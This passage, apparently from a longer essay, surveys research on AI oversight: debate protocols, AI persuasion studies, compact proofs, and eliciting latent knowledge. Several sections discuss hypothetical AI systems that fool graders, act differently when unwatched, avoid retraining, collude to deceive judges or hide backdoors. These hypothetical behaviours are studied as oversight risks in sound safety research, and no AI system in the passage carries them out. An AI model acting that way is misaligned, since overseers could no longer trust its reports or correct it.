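Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, but an interpreter far more capable than people would have a different advantage, because its checkers could have every activation in the network and still not understand them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested gaps in both information and ability across nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

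Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser throughout. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is easy for debate to win, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a harder test. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, a model with 7 billion weights. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, an older Gemini model showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge did better alone.

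More recent models have had better results, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic, free to agree, said whether it was correct. The weaker judge could see both the problem and the solution. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two.

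Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones only in the pairings where debate helped. Judges in those pairings also checked the critic's objections, while judges in the other pairings summarised the objections as if they were testimony and checked the solution itself much less often once a critic was involved. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat these differences as a hypothesis about why debate helped.

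In one of the successful pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, and the judge only 12.5%. The judge still benefited, probably because confirming that a proposed rule fails on one of the example grids is much easier than finding the right rule. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique.

The same procedure would suit claims about when a feature fires, because a critic could offer a counterexample for the checker to run through the subject model. A critic who says that a network's good behaviour is only a pretence also needs an objection the checker can test, but the debate format doesn't supply one.

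### When there is only one adviser

Most people who use an AI's answers hear from one model, with no opponent arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. Someone reading a feature label or an NLA's explanation is usually in that position too.

Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to ordinary use, where nobody assigns the adviser a wrong answer. On the questions with no hidden text or pictures, the adviser's choice was correct 84% of the time. Judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. A judge can have good overall accuracy in this setting without catching any of the adviser's mistakes, since always agreeing with the adviser would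 make it right 84% of the time. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

An opponent also seems to help people who start out with mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The debate group's change was about 19 points better, but it started ten points lower and so finished only about nine points ahead. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could also be chance.

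*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser when people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and language models told to judge as if they held particular people's beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Replacing human judges with such models might therefore improve accuracy, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the judge as well as the adviser.

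### How success changes as the gap grows

If debate is to help with an interpreter far beyond human ability, its results should hold up as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They gave each language model one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater trying to mislead the judge, D. The judge's chance of success is

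1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

The judge succeeds half the time if the two ratings are equal, and 64% of the time if its rating is 100 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability made little difference to judging or misleading. It is encouraging that stronger debaters didn't mislead judges more often, but this also means that a judge's success depended mostly on its own ability, which is fixed if the judge is a person.

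Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability. At that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Even with the best number of links, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%. A judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time, and the estimate approaches that level as the gap grows.

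The researchers extrapolated the 51.7% from straight lines fitted to a limited range of models, and they assumed that the chain's links are independent. They also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, which may be too optimistic because more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The suggested reason is that a weak judge can follow small steps towards agreement more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments. But the judge depends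 on the advisers' cooperation. If both make the same mistake, or have the same reason to hide something, there may be no disagreement to resolve.

### Teaching grandmasters what a chess network knows

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI's interpretation of a network when they couldn't have produced that interpretation themselves. A study of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, comes closer. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

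The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, much like an SAE feature. They took a line of play that AlphaZero chose and compared it with weaker lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the direction v with the smallest total weight for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation on the chosen line and z⁻ is its activation on a rejected one. The direction therefore measures something that is more present in the plans AlphaZero prefers. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

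This produced many directions, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the later version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts the student could learn, which ruled out 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts could be described about as well using activations from human games. This left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

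The grandmasters received no written explanation of these concepts. According to Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes on interpretability, they first solved positions without help, then studied examples, and finally solved new positions involving the same concepts. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where most of the play is happening, but AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and regroups its pieces on the other side. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples.

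This is good evidence that the concepts can be learned and that they help people find strong moves. The grandmasters had to use what they had learned in positions whose solutions they hadn't seen, so the result doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounded convincing. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The student networks showed such an effect, since training them on one concept also improved their play in unrelated positions, though by less.

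The result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a player can learn which moves AlphaZero prefers from well-chosen examples even if AlphaZero doesn't use the extracted direction to choose them. Testing whether it uses the direction requires changing the activations. Schut and colleagues did this when validating their method on concepts people already knew, and found that strengthening a concept's direction made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better.

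Chess is an unusually favourable case. The researchers scored the grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero, which makes sense only because AlphaZero's moves win games. Someone who can't see why the quiet queen move is good can still play on from the position many times and count the results. Suppose instead that an AI interpreter taught people to recognise activations that supposedly reveal a hidden goal, and that their judgements came to match the interpreter's on new examples. This would show that they had learned its categories, but not that the categories were right, because there is no equivalent of winning games to test them against.

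The researchers kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which was sensible for teaching. A checker can't select concepts this way, because the most important fact about a network might be hard to teach.

### How much a feeling of conviction is worth

When checkers can't test a claim, they may have little to go on except how convinced they feel. The best recent evidence on how an AI can influence that feeling comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most cases, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

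The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still less persuasive than the AI, but by a smaller margin. A separate experiment measured how much more real money was raised for charity by a fundraising conversation than by a conversation about something else. The increase was more than three times as large with an AI as with professional fundraisers.

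The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Persuasiveness therefore apparently depended on how many claims a persuader made, whether or not they were true.

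The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

This matters for NLAs and other methods that produce long explanations full of specific claims, many of them false. A reader may find such an explanation convincing because it is so detailed. The persuasion study suggests that it would partly help to limit an explainer to a few claims at a time and test each one before reading more. Limiting length alone wouldn't be enough, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as expert debaters.

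The result may not apply directly to checkers, because the participants were paid survey-takers, not trained checkers, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The topics were political, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That decline would be little help to a checker who has to decide within days whether a model is safe to release.

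A judge's confidence is more informative when an opponent has had a chance to object. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates also stated how confident they were. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. These judges saw verified quotes and heard both sides, unlike the participants in the persuasion study.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured which side of subjective questions each model favoured, then found that models argued more persuasively for that side. If this held for more capable systems, an explainer would find it harder to argue for an account it believed to be false. The paper leaves open whether it would hold, and Khan and colleagues' experiments with single advisers give some reason for doubt, because selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped advisers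 defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Training an explainer to satisfy its readers would involve much more selection of this kind.

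## Can a claim be verified by someone who could not have found it?

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. To factor 8,051 by trial division, a person has to try 22 primes before reaching 83, which works. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens with larger numbers. A laptop could multiply two proposed factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge, in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the correct factors. The person who does the multiplication doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the factors.

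The post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* contrasts a mathematical proof, which readers can check without trusting the mathematician, with a chess move, which they can judge only if they trust the player or are good at chess themselves. An explanation of a network could be like either, depending on what it claims.

### Two debaters and a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a theoretical proposal about how much a limited judge can check. The judge can do only a modest amount of computation (polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the question's length). Alone, the judge can answer the class of problems called P. If one powerful adviser supplies a solution to check, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, which include questions about a number's factors. With two opposing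 advisers who take enough turns and play perfectly, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and she answers 97 and 76. The first count is right and the second is wrong, so her opponent Bob points to the upper half. Alice then splits that half, and after ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. The judge has done a few additions and one test instead of 1,024. If Alice's claim had been true, she could have given correct counts at every step, and Bob would have had no false one to point to.

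Checking a count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take only a hundred halvings, but Bob would have to count primes over enormous ranges to know which half was false each time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and leave it to experiments to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when people are the judges.

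For a computation that the debaters can actually carry out, the judge's task can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have Alice write down the result of every step. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the computation consists of s elementary steps (logic gates), the judge has to read at most

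log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm covers Bob's choice of step, and the other three bits are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. For a trillion steps, the total is about 43 bits.

Running a neural network is also a computation of this kind, so two debaters could help a judge check any calculation from the network's weights that follows an agreed procedure. The judge wouldn't need to follow the whole calculation, but people would first have to agree that the procedure measures what the claim is about.

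The judge may not need to know what the terms in a claim mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge can check from its logical form.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail when the debaters' abilities are limited. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find.

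They illustrate this with the number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, splits the range where the smaller factor could be into two parts, and says that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one part does but can't tell which, because always being able to tell would mean being able to factor the number. After many such splits, a judge who checks one narrow range will almost certainly find no factor there, just as if the argument were sound.

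Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They saw nothing comparable for an honest debater to point out in the physics arguments. To build a misleading argument, they say, a debater can choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, then repeat. Eventually the debater either reaches something true to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

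This also makes it harder to confirm true interpretations. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are entitled to be 90% confident of many things that they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson. Similarly, an AI that had studied thousands of networks might recognise a pattern that it couldn't prove step by step to its checkers. If they accepted only step-by-step arguments, they would have to reject some of its correct findings.

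In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) remove the need for unlimited computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written that way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

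### Giving each step a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that sub-claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, but only if she gets the direction right.

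Bob can reject Alice's argument without finding the flaw in it. Suppose one of her 100 sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little.

The theorem has two parts. The first protects the judge. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward close to a limit that depends on how often her answers are right. The second part says that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every sub-question herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if

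P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being changed to the wrong answer.

The researchers give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If each step fails 1% of the time and no two fail together, the argument fails every time.

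The theorem also assumes that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that someone could check with the help of human judgement, and that this judgement is right about the final question. The number of sub-claims at each stage, q, must stay small, because the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem describes the best strategies, which training might not find. The proof was also hard to get right. An earlier version of the main theorem mishandled stability, an error that three of the authors found and corrected.

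Stability matters a great deal for interpretations. Suppose an explainer claims that none of the 34 million features in a dictionary helps a network deceive people. A single exception would make the claim false. Repeatedly splitting the features in half keeps ρ at 2 but takes 26 levels. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, which is about 1 in 134 million here. Bob would have to be accurate enough to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, and the theorem's bound on his work grows with the inverse square of the margin. By that bound, checking all 34 million features would take less work.

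A claim that most of the features concern grammar is more like the drug example, because a few wrong labels wouldn't change it. The protocol is therefore most useful for claims with a lot of overlapping support and least useful for claims that nothing dangerous is present, which are the ones people responsible for safety would most like to confirm.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

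A debate over an interpretation still ends with a person's judgement. Another approach is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with a very small transformer, the type of network that chatbots use. Their transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

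There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one can prove the network's accuracy by trying them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied how the network works. Its attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. If the input is 10, 12, 3 and 7, the 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as the 10, so the network outputs 12.

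The researchers used this account to avoid most of the calculation. Wherever a proof skipped some detail of the network, it had to assume that the detail took the value most harmful to accuracy. One step, for example, shows that if the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The proofs differ greatly in length and in how much accuracy they guarantee:

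| How the proof works | Approximate operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Tries only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two parts of the network | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four guarantees are correct, since none is higher than the true accuracy. The first equals it, and the other three are lower because the explanation leaves things out and the proof uses approximations. A checker can therefore compare two explanations by allowing each the same number of operations and seeing which gives the higher guarantee. The number of operations has to be limited because trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation.

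Gross and colleagues found some evidence that this grade reflects faithfulness. One group of proofs treats the attention mechanism as responding only to the size of each number, which is nearly but not exactly true. These proofs gave stronger guarantees for the copies of the network where this was closer to true, even though the proofs were equally long.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The grade doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds. But someone has to state the network's behaviour as a score over a defined set of inputs, which is easy for accuracy at finding the largest number but not for honesty.

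### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention mechanism multiplies several tables of numbers together, and each table is close to a simple pattern but has small irregularities. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the irregularities combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

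Checkers could accept an estimate instead of a guarantee. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case, they add up to 10,000. If they are independent and both signs are equally likely, the total is typically about 100. A heuristic explanation uses the typical total unless someone gives a reason to think that the errors are related. Gross and colleagues suggest such typical-case reasoning as future work, citing a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

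The estimate will be wrong if the errors are related in a way that nobody has pointed out. This is a serious risk if the explainer might be hiding something. A hidden mechanism could consist of many small effects that work together, and a dishonest explainer would not mention the connection. A worst-case proof doesn't have this problem, because leaving something out can only weaken its guarantee.

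The networks in the demonstration were far simpler than a chatbot. They had one layer and no neurons of the kind that the earlier labelling experiments studied. Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work, and they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody could try them all. A useful guarantee would therefore depend entirely on how complete the explanation was, and the dictionaries described earlier left a good deal of each model unexplained.

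### What a computer can confirm about a proof

Mathematicians already have more machine-made proofs than they can read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from about 4,000 problems, and most took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many of the proofs also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

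Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Lean is good at catching such errors, and it applies the same rules whether the author is a mathematician or an unreleased AI.

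However, Lean checks only that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, and people still have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used them to describe a company's accounts could prove that income minus costs is never below zero, even for a bankrupt company. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the company was solvent.

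Checking a statement is a far smaller task for people than checking its proof, because the statement is usually much shorter. In advanced mathematics, though, judging the definitions may take a specialist. Letting the same AI choose the statement and prove it is also risky, because the AI could pick a version that is easier to prove than the one people wanted. Checkers can guard against this by deciding on the statement before they ask for a proof.

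Confirming a proof is also different from understanding it, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release said that people still needed time to understand the results and fit them into existing knowledge, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Confirmation might be enough for some decisions about a network. For example, a proof that a network almost never produces a certain output would be useful even if nobody could follow it.

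### Which interpretations have a formal statement

Each of the first three levels of interpretation has versions that a machine could check, but these are usually narrower than what the explainer wanted to say:

| Level | A version that a machine could check | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. When a feature fires | It fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" throughout a fixed collection of texts | For a label such as "deception", which texts count |
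| 2. What a feature causes | Turning it up by a set amount makes certain listed words more likely | Whether those words amount to talk of "reputation" |
| 3. How parts combine | The named parts alone give the right answer on at least 95% of a defined set of inputs | Whether those inputs are like the ones that matter in use |
| 4. What the network wants | None that researchers agree on | What it means for a network to want something |

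A capable explainer would have the most freedom in the last column. If it claims that a feature represents deception and also chooses which texts count as deceptive, even a perfect proof shows only that the feature matches the texts the explainer chose. Checkers would do better to choose the texts themselves, though they might then miss kinds of deception they don't recognise.

### Networks larger than any account of them

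A common objection to interpretability is that a useful network will always contain more than a person can understand. Any explanation short enough to follow must leave something out, and that could be the dangerous part.

One proposed response is to prove properties of the whole network. A model checker is a program that works out whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state. It could examine a network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and prove, for example, that a robot arm never exceeds a certain speed when a person is within reach. People would have to understand the property and the program that checks the proof, but not the network or the proof.

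It is an open question whether this is feasible for large networks. Gross and colleagues write that existing verification methods tend to need too much computation as networks grow, and that the methods for verifying a particular network cover only small changes to its inputs. Defining the property also requires a formal description of the world. For the robot arm, that means describing people, distances and faulty sensors. Describing every situation in which a chatbot could mislead someone seems much harder.

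In a related proposal, people would use what an AI has learned to build a model of the world that they fully understand. They would discard whatever they couldn't understand and base their decisions on the model. Its proponents think this could work for knowledge about the world but not for policies, because even in a world as simple as the game of Go, the best policy may be far too complicated for people to understand.

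*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* suggests having an AI write a new, readable program to do the network's job. People could then check the program without trusting the AI that wrote it, provided they could find any backdoor it had hidden in the code. The post argues that if no readable program could do the job, a full interpretation of the network would be impossible too. One commenter doubts that the strongest chess networks will ever be fully interpreted, because sometimes the only answer to "why?" will be that a move works well on average. The author replies that such an answer is acceptable if people can understand the rule itself.

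The objection about size is a convincing reason not to expect a complete explanation of a network, but many useful claims don't need one. For example, researchers could confirm, without understanding the rest of the network, that changing the Texas features changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But to confirm that nothing in the network would lead it to deceive its developers, they would need evidence about all of it, including the parts that no explanation describes.

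## Could humans confirm a claim about what a network wants?

To check a claim that a network wants to deceive its developers, people first have to decide what "wants" means. They use the word in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence.

### Three meanings of "wants"

In the most demanding sense of the word, a network "wants" an outcome if it stores a representation of that outcome which steers its choices. A route planner stores a destination in this way. If someone changes the destination, the planner finds new roads, even ones it has never used. To check whether a network has such a goal, an experimenter would change the activations that supposedly represent it and see whether the network starts working towards something else by whatever means are available. If the network only stops working, the change may have damaged it.

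Even a successful change to the activations leaves some doubt about what they represent. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Similarly, a state that steers a network away from retraining might represent retraining, any change to its weights, or any interruption of its work.

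"Wants" can also describe a pattern of choices: across many different situations, the network does whatever leads to a particular outcome, even when it has to give up something else. Humans can test for this pattern without looking inside the network, but the situations must vary widely, because a network that avoids retraining in one setting may only be repeating a habit. The pattern can also exist without a stored goal, since thousands of separate habits could produce the same choices.

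The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a third meaning, which he called the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict it by treating it as though it had them. He described a chess program that seemed to think it should bring its queen out early, although no part of the program stated this rule. A claim about a network's goal gains support if it predicts new behaviour better than a simpler account does, such as that the network repeats whatever scored well in similar training examples. Treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees doesn't pass this test, because a one-line description of its switch predicts its behaviour just as well.

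The same network can want something in one of these senses and not in another. Its weights could already store a goal that won't affect its behaviour until it can edit those weights. A network that stored no goal could still be dangerous if it had a collection of habits that reliably defeated retraining. An explainer should therefore say which sense it means before the tests begin. Otherwise, if changing the supposed goal had no effect, the explainer could switch to claiming that the network only behaves as if it had one.

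Asking the network what it wants doesn't settle the question in any of these senses. Šekrst and Geld discuss Dennett's approach to human self-reports, which treats people's reports as evidence of what they believe about their own states and leaves open whether those beliefs are true.

### Goals that pass the same tests

Suppose a network has always done its assigned work well. It might want to do the task, to please whoever grades the task, or to do the task only while someone is watching. These goals predict the same behaviour in some situations and different behaviour in others:

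| Situation | Wants to do the task | Wants to please the grader | Wants to do the task while watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, with an accurate grader | Does the task | Does the task | Does the task |
| Watched, with a grader it can fool | Does the task | Fools the grader | Does the task |
| Unwatched, with an accurate grader | Does the task | Does the task | Does something else |

Repeating tests like the first row can't separate the three goals, however many times it is done. Telling all three apart requires both of the other situations, and the last one works only if the network believes that nobody is watching, which is hard to arrange if the network can recognise tests. Even then, a fourth goal could fit all three rows, such as doing the task until a chance comes to escape human control. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence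 fits more than one theory.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a precise version of the problem. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if

best policies for U in σ = best policies for Ũ in σ, for every training situation σ

If training doesn't favour any one of the networks that do perfectly in these situations, it may produce one that pursues Ũ elsewhere, even though the developers rewarded U. The network can remain just as capable in the new situations, so its failure may not look like incompetence. The proof is about what training can produce, but a checker who observes behaviour only in the same situations also can't tell from that behaviour whether the network pursues U or Ũ.

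Passing many tests can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10% chance that an interpretation is false and runs ten independent tests. The interpretation would pass each test 99% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. If it passes all ten, the chance that it is false becomes

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰)

or about 4%. Now suppose that, whenever the interpretation is false, the explainer has chosen it to pass as often as a true one would. The results no longer favour either possibility, and the chance stays at 10% after ten tests or ten thousand. The checker sees the same ten passes either way.

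A test's value depends on how differently true and false interpretations would perform on it. Passing a test that a true interpretation passes 99% of the time and a false one 10% of the time would lower the chance that the interpretation is false from 10% to about 1%. Doing the same with the weaker tests would take about 24 of them, and they would have to be independent. If they all had the same blind spot, so that an interpretation that passed one would pass them all, ten passes would lower the chance only to about 9%.

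### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which people ask an AI about a plain fact instead of a goal. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these actions might protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account to forecast the video correctly, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

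The researchers want to train a reporter, an addition to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training such a reporter is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.

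Two very different reporters could score perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted video. In easy cases they agree, because the person would be right. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

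Training on more easy questions would not help, since both reporters already answer them correctly. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes. The same could happen with a question about goals. If people asked a human simulator whether a network wants to avoid being retrained, it would give the answer they could have worked out themselves from the network's behaviour.

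Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question that people understand, and anyone standing in front of an empty pedestal could see that "yes" was wrong. They set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do, which people can't check by looking.

### Attempts to train an honest reporter

The researchers proposed training methods and then tried to describe a plausible case in which each would fail. They rejected a method if they found even one such case, however unlikely. The failures therefore show only that nobody has a convincing reason to rely on these methods for every possible network, and the methods might still work in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

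Some proposals try to get reliable answers to harder questions, for example by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, an observer who thinks of only three will probably miss it, and a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, will still answer correctly, yet it could miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

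AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants would be honest. But explaining everything the predictor had learned might take far more computing power than training it did, and the researchers want a method that takes only slightly more than building the unsafe system. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive to skip the method.

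Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. However, the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the model of people stays the same size, so the human simulator could be simpler for a large enough predictor.

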